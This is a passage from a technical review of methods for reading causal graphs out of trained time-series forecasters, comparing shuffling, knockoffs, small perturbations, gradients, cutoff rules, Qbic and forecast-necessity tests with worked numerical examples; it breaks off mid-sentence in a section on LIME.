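The result is a map of when each series mattered to each forecast, and averaging it over time gives a summary graph. UnCLe is a purpose-built network, but this step would work with any forecaster and takes one pass per series plus a baseline pass. It doesn't identify lags, because shuffling a series disturbs every lag at once. If the model makes slight use of an irrelevant series, shuffling that series raises the error at some moments and lowers it at others, but only the rises count because negative values are cut off.

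To test the map, Bi and colleagues simulated two series that take turns driving each other:

X(t) = a Y(t−1) + noise

Y(t) = b X(t−1) + noise

The pair (a, b) switches between (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7) every 400 steps, and the stronger arrow on UnCLe's map changed direction soon after each switch. The model need not have learned the switching for this to happen. By the formula 2bcV, even if the model's coefficient c for the effect of X on Y never changed, the gain would be seven times as large with b at 0.7 as with b at 0.1, for the same variance of X. A clamp would give the same response throughout. An error map therefore depends on both the model and the current data, so a change in the map does not prove that the model's behaviour has changed.

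On a harder simulation with eight series and several simultaneous switches, UnCLe's AUROC was 0.921. The best possible fixed graph would have scored 0.905, so tracking the changes helped little. On recordings of a person jumping, the maps changed between crouch, flight and landing in ways that make anatomical sense. Bi and colleagues also report that UnCLe recovered the links between adjacent joints better than two other methods, but their own figures contradict this, since UnCLe missed 62% of those links and the rival method JRNGC missed 60%.

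UnCLe also provides a rare direct comparison of replacements on the same kind of model. The data came from Lorenz-96, a simplified weather simulation, with 20 series over 250 steps. Shuffling reached an average AUROC of 0.999, adding random noise 0.981, and setting the series to zero 0.974. Bi and colleagues call this a significant advantage and attribute it to the fact that shuffling removes the information in a series but keeps the distribution of its values. However, the differences between the averages are much smaller than the spread between runs, which was 0.056 for noise and 0.082 for zeros. The results do suggest that zeros occasionally fail badly and shuffling rarely does.

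Probing also did better than reading the network's weights. UnCLe has matrices meant to represent the links between series. On the second of three Lorenz simulations, the graph from these matrices had an AUPRC (a summary of precision and recall over all thresholds) of 0.53, compared with 0.80 for the graph from shuffling.

**What shuffling breaks.** Shuffling in time keeps the distribution of single values but destroys the resemblance between neighbours. To see the consequence, take the strongly correlated series x from before and a forecaster that correctly predicts y from the latest change in x:

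y(t) = x(t−1) − x(t−2) + noise

Because neighbouring values are alike, the change between them has a variance of only 0.1. This change is all that x contributes to the forecast, so a forecaster with no access to x would have a mean squared error 0.1 higher. The table shows how much each replacement raises the error.

| Values replaced | Replacement | Rise in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| x(t−1) and x(t−2) | zeros | 0.1 |
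| x(t−1) and x(t−2) | the same stretch from another window | 0.2 |
| x(t−1) only | zero | 1 |
| x(t−1) only | a value from another window | 2 |
| x(t−1) and x(t−2) | values shuffled in time | 2.1 |

Replacing a whole stretch of the input with a borrowed one, as TIME does, gives a score close to the true contribution. If only a single value is borrowed, the score is twenty times too large, because the forecaster receives a jump in x that never occurs in the data. The shuffle used by Bi and colleagues has the same effect. An arrow can therefore have a large score either because the input is informative or because the model takes differences between similar inputs.

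Sood and Craven acknowledge that off-distribution inputs inflate the scores of correlated variables. Borrowing whole stretches solves this problem within a series but not between series, since it can combine the rainfall of a storm with the river levels of a drought. They recommend replacing correlated series together, which TIME allows, but the group then gets one score, so the analyst can't tell which of its members the model relies on.

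### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of a set of variables that keep the variables' correlations with one another. Statisticians developed them to choose variables for a model while limiting false discoveries. *Causal Inference in Non-linear Time-series using Deep Networks and Knockoff Counterfactuals* (Ahmad, Shadaydeh and Denzler, 2021) used them as replacement inputs for a forecaster.

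Let Z be the original variables and Z̃ their knockoffs. Swapping any of the variables with their own knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of (Z, Z̃) unchanged. The knockoffs must also carry no information about the target beyond what Z already gives, which holds if the procedure that generates them never uses the target. For normal variables with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, drawing from this distribution satisfies both conditions:

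Z̃ given Z ~ N( (I − SΣ⁻¹) Z, 2S − SΣ⁻¹S )

The analyst chooses the diagonal matrix S. Larger entries make each knockoff less similar to its original, which makes the probe stronger. Their size is limited because 2Σ − S must have no negative eigenvalues.

That limit is severe when the inputs are strongly correlated. In the example with x(t−1) and x(t−2), the correlation is 0.95 and the smaller eigenvalue of Σ is 0.05. If the two lags get equal entries in S, those entries can be at most 0.1, so each knockoff has a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original. Putting the knockoff of x(t−1) into the forecaster raises the mean squared error by 0.2, compared with 2 for a value from another window. The knockoff keeps the input realistic, but its effect is so small that noise could hide a real dependence. Other methods that keep the input realistic face the same problem, because when two inputs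 nearly always move together, the data contain few cases in which only one of them changes.

Ahmad and colleagues trained DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts probability distributions, and replaced one whole series at a time. Their score is the logarithm of a ratio of errors:

score(i → j) = ln( error for j with i replaced / original error for j )

They repeated this over many records and drew an arrow if the average differed significantly from zero. The test data came from a small ecosystem simulation in which sunlight and air temperature drive plant growth and respiration. Knockoffs recovered the arrows best, followed by replacing the series with its mean. Replacing it with an unrelated series from a different distribution did worst and produced many false arrows. This would be expected if the model gives small accidental weights to series it doesn't need. A coefficient of 0.02 is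 harmless for ordinary inputs, but with an input 50 units out of range it changes the forecast by 1.

The following year, Ahmad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2022), in *Causal Discovery using Model Invariance through Knockoff Interventions*, changed the decision rule. They collected the forecast errors with and without the replacement and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between the cumulative curves:

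D = √( nm / (n + m) ) × max | R(e) − R̃(e) |

Here R and R̃ are the shares of errors below e before and after the replacement, and n and m are the numbers of errors. The test is sensitive to changes in the spread of the errors as well as their average. On simulated systems of five series, knockoffs again did best. Values drawn uniformly between the minimum and maximum of the series came a close second, and they take one line of code to generate.

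Both studies used three years of daily flow from three stations on rivers in the upper Danube basin. Water from the Iller at Kempten reaches the Danube at Dillingen within about a day, and the third station, on the Isar, should have no direct link with either, so only one of the six possible arrows, from the Iller to the Danube, should be correct. In 2021 the knockoff method found this arrow and a false one from the Isar to the Danube. In 2022 it found only the correct one. Uniform replacement values and the out-of-distribution series each added one false arrow, and the series mean missed the correct arrow and added three false ones. This ranking agrees with the simulations, but six possible arrows are very little evidence, and the knockoff result differed between the two studies even though they used the same rivers.

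Neither study identifies lags, since each replacement covers a whole series. The swap condition in both papers applies across series, not across time, so it does not guarantee that a knockoff value fits with the values before and after it. An analyst could get both the lags and this guarantee by treating every lag of every series as a separate variable. But with the series x and a long window, the knockoffs would then have a correlation of about 0.95 with their originals, so replacing the originals with them would test very little.

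### Small changes and gradients

A small enough change stays within the data even when neighbouring values are alike. Huang, Yao and Divakaran (2025), in *Transforming Causality*, raise and lower each past value by a small step ε and take the difference between the two forecasts:

D(i, j, s) = F_j( X_i(s) + ε ) − F_j( X_i(s) − ε )

F_j is the forecast of series j, and X_i(s) is the value of series i at position s in the window. Each series is scaled so that its 5th percentile becomes 0 and its 95th becomes 1, and ε is set to 0.05. For the series x, this is a shift of 0.16 in the original units. The standard deviation of a value given its neighbours is larger, at 0.23, so the altered window would not look unusual.

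Changing the value in both directions cancels the effect of curvature. If a forecast contains the square of an input and the input is 0.5, the true slope is 1. Raising the input by 0.05 gives an estimated slope of 1.05, but taking the difference between the forecasts with the input raised and lowered by 0.05, then dividing by 0.1, gives exactly 1.

Huang and colleagues average the differences over all training windows, divide them by the largest difference for the same target, and keep the results that are at least 0.15. Each arrow's lag is the position with the largest difference. The formulas take absolute values only at the end, so influences that change sign, like that of temperature on electricity demand, could cancel out in the average. The division, as printed, also uses the largest signed difference, which inflates the scores of a target whose strongest influence is negative. Taking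 absolute values before averaging solves both problems.

The experiments used a four-layer transformer with eight past steps as input and tested it on small synthetic systems, Lorenz-96 and simulated brain scans. The reported F1 scores were 0.83, 0.84 and 0.80, against 0.74, 0.69 and 0.66 for CausalFormer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reported arrows that are real, and recall, the share of real arrows that the method reports. The difference in lag accuracy was larger. Of the arrows found, 98%, 99% and 100% had the right lag, against 61%, 42% and 41% for CausalFormer. These results show that small changes to the input can give accurate lags, but because each system had its own forecaster, they don't show how much of the advantage came from the probe.

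Small changes to an input can miss thresholds. Suppose a forecaster raises an alarm when pressure exceeds 5 bar, and the recorded pressure stays between 3 and 4. Changing the pressure by a few hundredths of a bar has no effect in any window, so the graph has no arrow from pressure to the alarm. Clamping the pressure to its recorded maximum has no effect either, because that is still below the threshold. Only a value above 5 bar, outside the recorded range, will show that the model depends on pressure.

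As ε shrinks, the two-sided difference divided by 2ε approaches the gradient, the slope of the forecast with respect to one input. Huang and colleagues call their method gradient-based, but it needs only forward passes, so it works without access to the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute the slopes directly. For 50 series and 20 lags, two-sided changes take 2,000 forward passes per window. Computing the slopes for all 1,000 inputs directly takes 50 backward passes, one per target.

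Gradients also have the best theoretical support. Wang and colleagues proved that an input's average squared sensitivity, H, is positive if and only if the input is a direct cause. The theorem assumes no misleading hidden influences, no effects within a time step, a long enough window and no exact cancellation.

1. If H is zero for an input, changing that input never changes the predicted distribution. The target is then independent of the input once all the other inputs are known. The reverse is also true.
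2. If an input is not a direct cause, the direct causes already fix the distribution of the target. The input adds nothing, so H is zero. This step uses the first three assumptions.
3. If an input is a direct cause and H were zero, the data would contain an independence that the graph does not imply. The fourth assumption rules that out, so H is positive.

With normal noise of constant variance, the slope of the point forecast can stand in for H. The theorem also requires that the inputs can take any combination of values within a box. If two series are exact copies, this condition fails, and no data can determine the slope for one of them alone. If they are only very similar, the theorem still holds for the best possible forecast, but a real forecaster may have learned the wrong slopes with almost no loss of accuracy. The model that split its weight between x(t−1) and x(t−2) is an example.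 Gradients avoid spikes in the input, but they do not make up for combinations of values missing from the data.

In practice, Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a forecast backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. They compute an input's relevance as its value times a gradient, with modified rules for attention and normalisation layers to reduce noise, and then average the absolute relevance over the data. In a linear model with standardised normal inputs, this average is about 0.8 times the absolute value of each coefficient, so it ranks the inputs in the same order as plain gradients. An input that is nearly constant apart from rare spikes has a smaller average absolute value after standardisation, so it scores lower for the same slope.

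A transformer's attention weights show how strongly each position draws on every other, but in a deep network they are a misleading guide to what the forecast depends on. Suppose that in the first layer the position for y takes in information from x, and in the second layer the position for the forecast attends only to y. The forecast then depends on x, but the second layer's weights show no attention to it. A position can also receive a weight of 0.9 and contribute almost nothing, because the next operation multiplies its content by almost zero. Wang and colleagues found that attention in deep transformers revealed little about the true structure. In one-layer transformers, where information cannot mix across layers, attention was much more accurate and agreed better with the relevance scores.

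The basic simulation had ten series, linear effects at lags of up to five steps, and about three direct causes per series. The transformer's F1 was 0.95, no better than the established linear methods DYNOTEARS (0.95) and VAR-LiNGAM (0.98). The transformer outperformed the other methods with nonlinear effects and more series. With 25 series, it scored 0.60, and the next best method, the independence-testing algorithm PCMCI, scored 0.39. But PCMCI was slightly ahead, at 0.62 to 0.58, when a small neural network generated the data and mixed the noise in with the causes.

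The method did much worse on data whose structure changes over time. With two linear regimes, F1 rose from 0.62 with 50,000 time steps to 0.79 with a million, but with ten regimes it rose only from 0.20 to 0.25. The scores were also biased towards recent values, with too much relevance at lag 1 even when the true causes were further back, so the method may underestimate lags.

None of this requires a transformer. A convolutional network did about as well in many settings. On realistic medical data with a known summary graph, a plain two-layer network had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for a simplified transformer. When data are scarce, a smaller forecaster may well give a better graph.

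Wang and colleagues also hid some of the variables, which breaks the first assumption. Recall stayed at 1.00 throughout, but precision fell steeply.

| Hidden variables | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

They attribute the decline to spurious links that the transformer learns when a common cause is missing. This surely happens in general, as with the two river gauges, but these figures are poor evidence of it. The researchers kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring inputs for each target, and the reported error counts imply about 30 arrows in every row, while the number of real arrows fell from about 27 to about 13. With so few real arrows, precision would be 0.44 even if every real arrow scored above every false one.

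PCMCI is more informative because it does not fix the number of arrows in advance. Its false arrows rose from 25 to 53 as the hidden variables increased to ten, so the missing variables did leave misleading patterns in the data. DYNOTEARS, which penalises extra arrows, reported no false ones and kept its F1 at 0.93. Wang and colleagues obtained better graphs by passing the transformer's arrows to a version of PCMCI that allows for hidden causes, but these estimate the data graph and no longer describe the forecaster.

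### Matching the probe to the purpose

Small two-sided changes at each lag, averaged over many windows, are a good default for describing how a fixed model behaves on ordinary inputs. They show the lag of each dependency, stay close to the data and need no access to the weights. If the weights are available, gradients provide the same information faster. Both methods can miss thresholds, so it is worth also trying a larger clamp and dividing its response by the size of the change. If the two figures agree, the choice of replacement hardly matters. If they don't, the analyst can check how far the clamped value lies from what its neighbours predict. If it is nine standard deviations away, the response is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary operation.

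Deciding whether a sensor is worth its cost requires knowing how much accuracy would be lost without it. Replacing the sensor's input with borrowed stretches measures this better than clamping it, but only for the present model. A retrained model might lose much less, because it could learn to get the same information from another series, so the final decision requires retraining.

Realistic inputs matter most for forming hypotheses about the data graph, because the model can only have learned about such inputs from the data. Knockoffs suit this purpose when it is important to avoid false arrows and the series are not too strongly correlated. Small changes or gradients are better for finding lags.

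Off-distribution inputs are also useful because operators need to know how a deployed model responds to inputs that training did not cover, such as those produced when a sensor fails, someone mistypes a reading, or a river rises above every recorded level. Probes limited to realistic inputs would not reveal these responses. The replacement should copy the expected event: a single extreme value for a transmission error, the last reading repeated for a stuck sensor, or a level beyond the record for a flood. In the model that uses the latest change in x, a stuck sensor makes the change zero and raises the mean squared error by only 0.1, which might go unnoticed for weeks. One false reading of 3 shifts the next forecast by about 3, although x normally moves it by about 0.3.

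## Turning influence scores into a graph

Clamping every variable gives a score for each possible arrow, but analysts must still decide which arrows to include in the graph. Almost every input has some effect on a trained network's output, so counting every response would give a 50-variable model nearly all 2,500 possible arrows. Analysts therefore keep only the arrows whose influence is large or useful enough, and the rule they use can affect the graph as much as the scores do.

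Fesanghary and Havaldar (2026), in *GRACE*, measured how much the cutoff can matter. They simulated systems of 20 to 100 series and estimated the links with DYNOTEARS, a linear method that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero. Drawing an arrow for every nonzero coefficient gave a structural F1 of 0.13 to 0.24. Keeping only coefficients above 0.05 raised it to between 0.82 and 0.91. They found this cutoff by comparing the results with the true graphs, which nobody can do with real data. The ideal cutoff also varied up to fivefold between datasets, for example from 0.038 to 0.188 with 20 series.

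### Cutoffs and fixed numbers of parents

The simplest rule is to draw an arrow wherever the score exceeds a fixed cutoff. Another is to keep a fixed number of parents (variables with an arrow into the target) for each target. Suppose a forecaster for the running example has learned the four real coefficients, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, but has also learned accidental coefficients between 0.02 and 0.06 for the other five pairs because its training record was short. The same scores then give several different graphs, depending on the rule and the cutoff or number of parents chosen.

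| Rule | Real arrows kept, out of 4 | Accidental arrows kept |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| Scores above 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Scores above 0.4 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest score for each target | 3 | 0 |
| Two largest scores for each target | 4 | 2 |

Choosing well requires knowing roughly how many arrows to expect. *Evaluation of Granger causality measures for constructing networks from multivariate time series* (2019) compares significance tests and size cutoffs with rules that keep a fixed share of all possible arrows. Those shares range from 0.6 to 1.4 times a reference density, which an analyst with real data does not have.

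Whether a score passes a fixed cutoff also depends on the units. If someone records z in centimetres instead of metres, an accidental response of z to x grows from 0.05 to 5 and exceeds the real response of y to x, which is 0.8. Standardising every series first prevents this.

Wang and colleagues keep three parents for every target. Three is the average in their simulations, but many targets have more or fewer. Even with no hidden variables, this fixed number caps precision at about 0.91, the figure they report. Raising the number from one to five improved recall but lowered precision. In a small test with five variables, keeping the 15 highest-ranked arrows in the whole graph was more accurate than keeping three per target.

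They also tried a cutoff that adapts to the number of inputs. With p variables and L lags, an input becomes a parent if its share of the target's total relevance exceeds 1/(L × p). With ten variables, the cutoff falls from 2% at five lags to 0.2% at 50, and precision fell as the lag window grew.

A weakness of these rules is that they give every target at least one parent. Some input always has the largest score, and unless all shares are equal, some input has more than an equal share. Huang and colleagues' rule, which keeps scores of at least 15% of the target's largest, has the same effect. Even a series of pure noise would therefore gain parents, whereas an absolute cutoff or a significance test can leave it with none.

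The exact cutoff doesn't matter when there is a wide gap between large and small scores, but forecasting models often don't produce such a gap. *A VAE-based Framework for Learning Multi-Level Neural Granger-Causal Connectivity* (2024) reports that the accuracy of graphs from forecasting models jumps once the cutoff passes a certain level, while the accuracy of graphs from generative models changes more gradually. It therefore helps to plot the number of arrows at different cutoffs before choosing one.

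Fesanghary and Havaldar train a model to create the gap. Each candidate arrow has a gate that multiplies its input, and a penalty on open gates pushes their values towards 0 or 1, so a cutoff of 0.5 works well. However, the user must then choose the penalty weight instead of the cutoff. With 100 series and 1,000 time steps, F1 was 0.90 at a weight of 0.01, 0.49 at 0.05 and 0.24 at 0.1. Their formula for setting the weight gave 0.92, but they fitted it to about 1,000 simulated systems with known graphs. The method also needed a preliminary round of independence tests to shorten the list of candidates, and F1 was below 0.02 without it. Because the gates belong to a new model, their graph does not describe a forecaster already in use.

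### Qbic

Redden and colleagues choose the number of arrows by checking how well the existing forecaster works without the inputs that a graph leaves out. They rank the candidate arrows by peak response, allowing at most one arrow between any two variables, and build graphs from the top arrow, the top two, and so on. For each graph they run the frozen model again with a mask that hides everything but a target's parents when the model forecasts that target. The graph's score is

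Qbic(G) = Σⱼ [ n log(MSEⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n) ]

Here n is the number of forecast time points, MSEⱼ is the mean squared error for variable j when the model uses only that variable's parents as inputs, kⱼ is the number of those parents, and λ sets the size of the penalty for each arrow. The logarithms are natural, and lower scores are better.

If a target has two parents, 500 time points and an error of 0.200, and a third parent lowers the error to 0.198, the first term falls by 500 × log(0.200/0.198), or about 5.0. At λ = 0.4, the value Redden and colleagues use, the penalty rises by only 0.4 × log(500), or 2.5, so the graph keeps the third parent's arrow. At λ = 1, the penalty rises by 6.2, so the graph drops the arrow.

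More generally, an arrow stays if it reduces the error by more than about λ log(n)/n, where n is the number of time points. At λ = 0.4, this threshold is 0.5% for 500 time points and 0.07% for 5,000, so a longer record can produce a denser graph from the same forecaster. Redden and colleagues report that results were broadly stable over a wide range of λ, which suggests that few arrows in their tests were as close to the threshold as the one in this example.

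The name refers to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between statistical models, which has the same form with λ = 1. But BIC compares separately fitted models, each with its own set of inputs. Qbic uses one model throughout and hides inputs that model was trained on, which causes several problems.

The value that replaces a hidden input affects the score. Suppose the data run from 0 to 1 and the mask sets hidden inputs to zero. A hidden input with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 then appears to stay at its minimum. If the model's coefficient for that input is correct, replacing it with zero raises the error about seven times as much as replacing it with its mean. Most of that rise comes from the wrong average level, not from losing the input's movements.

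Inputs that work together can also mislead the search. Suppose y equals u − v plus noise with variance 1, and the forecaster has learned this relationship correctly. The series u and v each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. When both are hidden by setting them to their means, the error is 1.1. Revealing only u raises the error to 2, because the model now adds u without subtracting v. Revealing both lowers it to 1. With 500 time points, the first term of Qbic rises by 299 when u is revealed, then falls by 347 when v is revealed too. The pair is worth keeping, but Redden and colleagues stop at the first stable minimum, so the search may end before it reaches the second arrow.

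Finally, Qbic, like TIME, measures error against the recorded data, so an arrow tends to disappear from the graph if its input makes the forecasts worse. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn about the data, but someone checking a model for faults would want to see that arrow. Comparing the masked forecasts with the model's unmasked forecasts, instead of with the data, would keep it.

Redden and colleagues tested Qbic on 28 sets of simulated brain scans. Its correlation with structural F1 averaged −0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.36 between datasets. The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.53 (standard deviation 0.43). Lower Qbic therefore usually meant a better graph, but the spread is so wide that Qbic must have predicted graph quality poorly on some datasets. The difference between the two correlations suggests that Qbic is better at detecting very bad graphs than at ranking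 good ones.

The graph with the lowest Qbic reached 91% of the best F1 available at any number of arrows. For comparison, if there were ten real arrows and the scores ranked them perfectly, keeping eight arrows would give 89% of the best F1 and keeping twelve would give 91%. Choosing the number of arrows by Qbic is thus about as good as using a count that is off by a fifth. The 91% doesn't measure the quality of the ranking, because if the scores are poor, the best available graph is poor too.

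Redden and colleagues checked how much the ranking matters by shuffling the entries of the influence tensor and repeating the selection. F1 fell sharply on the larger brain datasets but only slightly on small systems such as Lorenz-96 with ten variables. The small system is an easy test because many of its possible arrows are real. Fesanghary and Havaldar list four parents for each variable i in Lorenz-96: i − 2, i − 1, i itself and i + 1. Ten variables therefore have 40 real arrows out of 100 possible ones. A graph with one arrow for every pair, pointing in a random direction, and one from each variable to itself has 55 arrows, of which 25 are correct on average. Its F1 is about 0.53 without any information from the forecaster.

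### Choosing the lag

Qbic does not test the lags, because the mask hides or reveals whole variables. The lags depend entirely on the peak rule, which works when an input acts after one definite delay. But suppose a forecaster predicts soil moisture from rain on each of the last five days, with a weight of 0.2 per day, and from yesterday's irrigation, with a weight of 0.3. The peak rule ranks irrigation above rain, although a lasting increase in rain has more than three times the effect of an equal increase in irrigation. The five lags for rain are tied, so tiny accidental differences will determine which one the rule picks.

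Adding the responses over all lags measures total influence better, and gives 1.0 for rain and 0.3 for irrigation. The average lag for rain, weighted by response, is 3 days, which is a fair summary here. But if rain acted equally after one day and after nine, and at no other lag, the average would be 5 days, when rain has no effect. For the strongest pairs, showing the full set of responses is better.

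The peak also exaggerates weak pairs when the window is long. If the accidental responses at 20 lags are independent and normally distributed, the largest is typically about three times as large as a typical one. The analyst can add an unrelated series to the training data and clamp it in the same way. Its peak is exaggerated too, so it makes a fairer cutoff than a number chosen in advance.

Another approach is to select inputs separately at each lag. *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data* (2022) trains the network several times and keeps the inputs that score highly at a given lag in every run. Real inputs should rank high every time, while the order of irrelevant ones should change from run to run. This helps in finding the data graph, but an analyst studying a single deployed forecaster may need to know about an input that matters in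 one run and not in the others.

### Choosing the direction

Redden and colleagues say that their method allows cycles, and it can produce a loop through three or more variables or an arrow from a variable to itself. It cannot show two variables influencing each other, because it keeps only the stronger arrow of each pair. In a model of predators and prey, for example, the graph would always omit either the predators' effect on the prey or the prey's effect on the predators.

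In Lorenz-96, neighbouring variables drive each other, so with ten variables the rule excludes 10 of the 40 real arrows. F1 therefore cannot exceed 0.86, even if every other arrow is correct. Redden and colleagues report a best average F1 of 0.73 for this system, so the rule accounts for about half of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

The restriction is unnecessary for arrows with a delay. The effect of x(t−1) on the forecast of y(t) and the effect of y(t−1) on the forecast of x(t) are separate responses, and time order gives the direction of each. An analyst can keep both arrows if both effects are large.

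Arrows within one time step are harder. Suppose x has variance 1 and no memory, and

y(t) = 0.5 x(t) + noise

where the noise has variance 0.25. The best forecast of y from the present value of x has a coefficient of 0.5. The best forecast of x from the present value of y has a coefficient of 1.0, so the larger response points the wrong way. Standardising the series makes both coefficients 0.71, and the stronger arrow then depends only on how far each clamp happened to move its input. Since forecasts alone can't settle the direction, a line without an arrowhead would represent this correctly.

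Leaving out present values, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids the tie but can create false arrows at later lags. If w drives z after one step and z drives y within the same step, a forecaster without z(t) as an input will use w(t−1) to predict y(t). The graph then has a direct arrow from w to y, though w acts only through z. Wang and colleagues suggest passing the lagged arrows and all possible same-step links to a statistical method designed for both. That may improve an estimate of the data graph, but the arrow from w to y correctly describes the forecaster.

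### Testing whether a forecast needs an arrow

A large score shows that an input changes the forecast, but not that it improves the forecast. In *Beyond Coefficients*, Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge (2026) propose keeping an arrow only if removing it makes forecasts of new data reliably worse, a criterion they call forecast necessity.

They use NAVAR, a neural network that adds up a separate contribution from each variable at each lag:

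ŷᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ fᵢⱼ_ℓ( yⱼ(t−ℓ) )

The usual score for an arrow from j to i measures how much j's contributions vary over time. To test the arrow, Kuskova and colleagues set those contributions to zero and leave the rest of the model as it was, without retraining. At each time point in the test data they compute

d(t) = squared error without the arrow − squared error with it

They then apply a Diebold–Mariano test, a standard way to compare two sets of forecasts:

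DM = mean of d / standard error of that mean

The standard error accounts for correlation between forecast errors close together in time. A DM value above about 1.64 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for increased error.

Testing many arrows produces false positives. Among 16 variables there are 240 possible arrows, excluding those from a variable to itself, and about 12 would pass at the 5% level even if none mattered. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so an arrow passes only if its p-value is below about 0.0002. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false arrows among those that pass. Kuskova and colleagues recommend using one of these corrections when testing every arrow.

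The democracy study uses 16 indicators for 139 countries from 1990 to 2024, taken from V-Dem, a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. The researchers trained NAVAR on the first 30 years with an eight-year window and tested it on the last five. They illustrate the method with two possible influences on suffrage that V-Dem calls equal protection and equal access.

| Measure | Equal protection | Equal access |
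|---|---|---|
| NAVAR score | 0.0056 | 0.0065 |
| Error with the arrow | 0.5766956 | 0.5766956 |
| Error without the arrow | 0.5767076 | 0.5766984 |
| DM statistic | 5.54 | 1.02 |
| p-value | 0.000000015 | 0.15 |

Equal access has the higher score, but only equal protection passes the test, and it would still pass with the Bonferroni correction. This example supports Kuskova and colleagues' main argument that a score's size does not show whether the forecast depends on the arrow.

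The test result is much weaker evidence that equal protection matters, because removing it raises the error by only about 0.002%. The paper gives the average difference as 0.0000176, but the two errors it lists differ by 0.0000120. Even the larger figure is only 0.003% of the error. A tiny effect can pass the test if it is consistent enough over 695 forecasts. These forecasts are also less independent than they look, because events such as the pandemic affected many countries in the same year. Allowing for related errors within each country does not correct for this, so the true p-value is probably larger. A necessity test should therefore also require a minimum rise in error, chosen before looking at the results.

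### Redundant inputs

The difference between a score and a necessity test follows from a short formula. Let e be the full model's error, the recorded value minus the forecast, and let f be the contribution that the analyst removes. The error without the arrow is e + f, so the mean squared error rises by

mean(f²) + 2 mean(e f)

The first part is the size of the contribution, which the score roughly measures. The second part depends on whether the contribution moves the forecast in the right direction. If the full forecast tends to overshoot because of f, e and f have opposite signs, and the two parts can cancel.

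This happens easily when inputs are redundant, meaning they carry the same information. Suppose two sensors, A and B, record the same quantity x, which has variance 1, and y is 0.8x plus noise. A forecaster can divide the weight between the sensors in many ways.

| Weights on A and B | Rise in error without A | Rise in error without B | Rise in error without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
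| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.60 |

Sensor B has a weight of 0.4 in both the second and third forecasters, so its score is the same in both. Removing it makes the second forecaster less accurate but not the third, which overshoots with both sensors and undershoots by the same amount with only A. An arrow can therefore have a large score even if the forecast does not need it.

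The second forecaster shows a limit of testing without retraining. Both arrows pass the test, although a model could be trained to forecast well from either sensor alone. Kuskova and colleagues acknowledge that their test ignores how the rest of the model would adapt. This is an advantage for describing an existing forecaster, because that forecaster would get worse if either sensor failed. The test is misleading only if it is used to decide whether good forecasts require both sensors.

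*From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (Zaytsev, Kuskova and Coppedge, 2026) describes a version that re-estimates the model after each removal. This can go wrong in the opposite way. With the two sensors, a re-estimated model does just as well when either A or B is removed, so both arrows fail the test. If the analyst then deletes both, the error rises by 0.64. The analyst can avoid this by removing one arrow at a time and repeating the tests after each removal, or by testing closely related inputs as a group.

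On the V-Dem data, the procedure kept 166 of the 240 arrows. Keeping all 240 made the forecasts 0.9% worse on a standard error measure for probabilistic forecasts, so accuracy alone is little reason to prefer the smaller graph. Using 166 arrows from a linear model instead made the forecasts 14.5% worse.

A simple cutoff can also miss an important dependence when inputs are redundant. If ten sensors record x and the forecaster gives each a weight of 0.08, a cutoff of 0.1 removes all ten arrows, even though the forecast depends strongly on x. Clamping all ten sensors together would show a combined response of 0.8.

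Coppedge, Zaytsev and Kuskova (2026), in *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, applied the necessity test to 23 variables in 113 countries. They used outside knowledge to specify in advance that five variables, on matters such as geography and colonial history, could be causes but not effects. This reduced the possible arrows from 506 to 396. Of these, 160 passed the necessity test, a statistical test. A further cutoff on the size of the rise in error, set from the distribution of those rises, removed nearly half of the 160 arrows and left 84.

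The final graph has arrows in both directions between democracy and the institutions that support it, including civil society and the rule of law. Allowing only one arrow per pair would have removed one direction of each relationship. Coppedge and colleagues also retrained the model with different random seeds, and the arrows from these institutions to democracy appeared every time.

Such stability makes an arrow more credible, but the arrow still does not fully describe the influence. *Function-Valued Causal Influence in Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) reports that single-number scores change little with random variation in training, yet consistently miss an influence's sign, its shape and how it depends on circumstances. Coppedge and colleagues found a clear case in the effect of national income on democracy. A linear model of the same data showed no direct effect, while NAVAR showed a necessary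 one that changes direction with a country's level of development. The arrow belongs in the graph, but a single strength and lag cannot show that the effect is positive in some countries and negative in others.

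## How LIME and SHAP differ from a global graph

The distinction between local attributions such as LIME and SHAP and a global graph, which Redden and colleagues also draw, is not sharp. An analyst who computes local scores for every target and averages them over many windows fills the same array of source, target and lag that clamping does. Redden and colleagues use a single clamp in a single window, which is itself a local measurement. The methods differ in what each score measures, the baseline it uses, and how the analyst combines scores from different windows.

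### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) for classifiers. LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single input. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series* (Saluja, Malhi and colleagues, 2021) applied LIME to a forecaster by treating each lagged value as a separate feature. A window of three series and three lags then has nine features, and LIME explains one forecast in four steps.

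1. Make many altered copies of the window by changing its values at random.
2. Run the forecaster on each copy and record the forecast for one target.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original window.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the weighted copies and read off its coefficients.

For a linear fit, this amounts to finding the g that minimises

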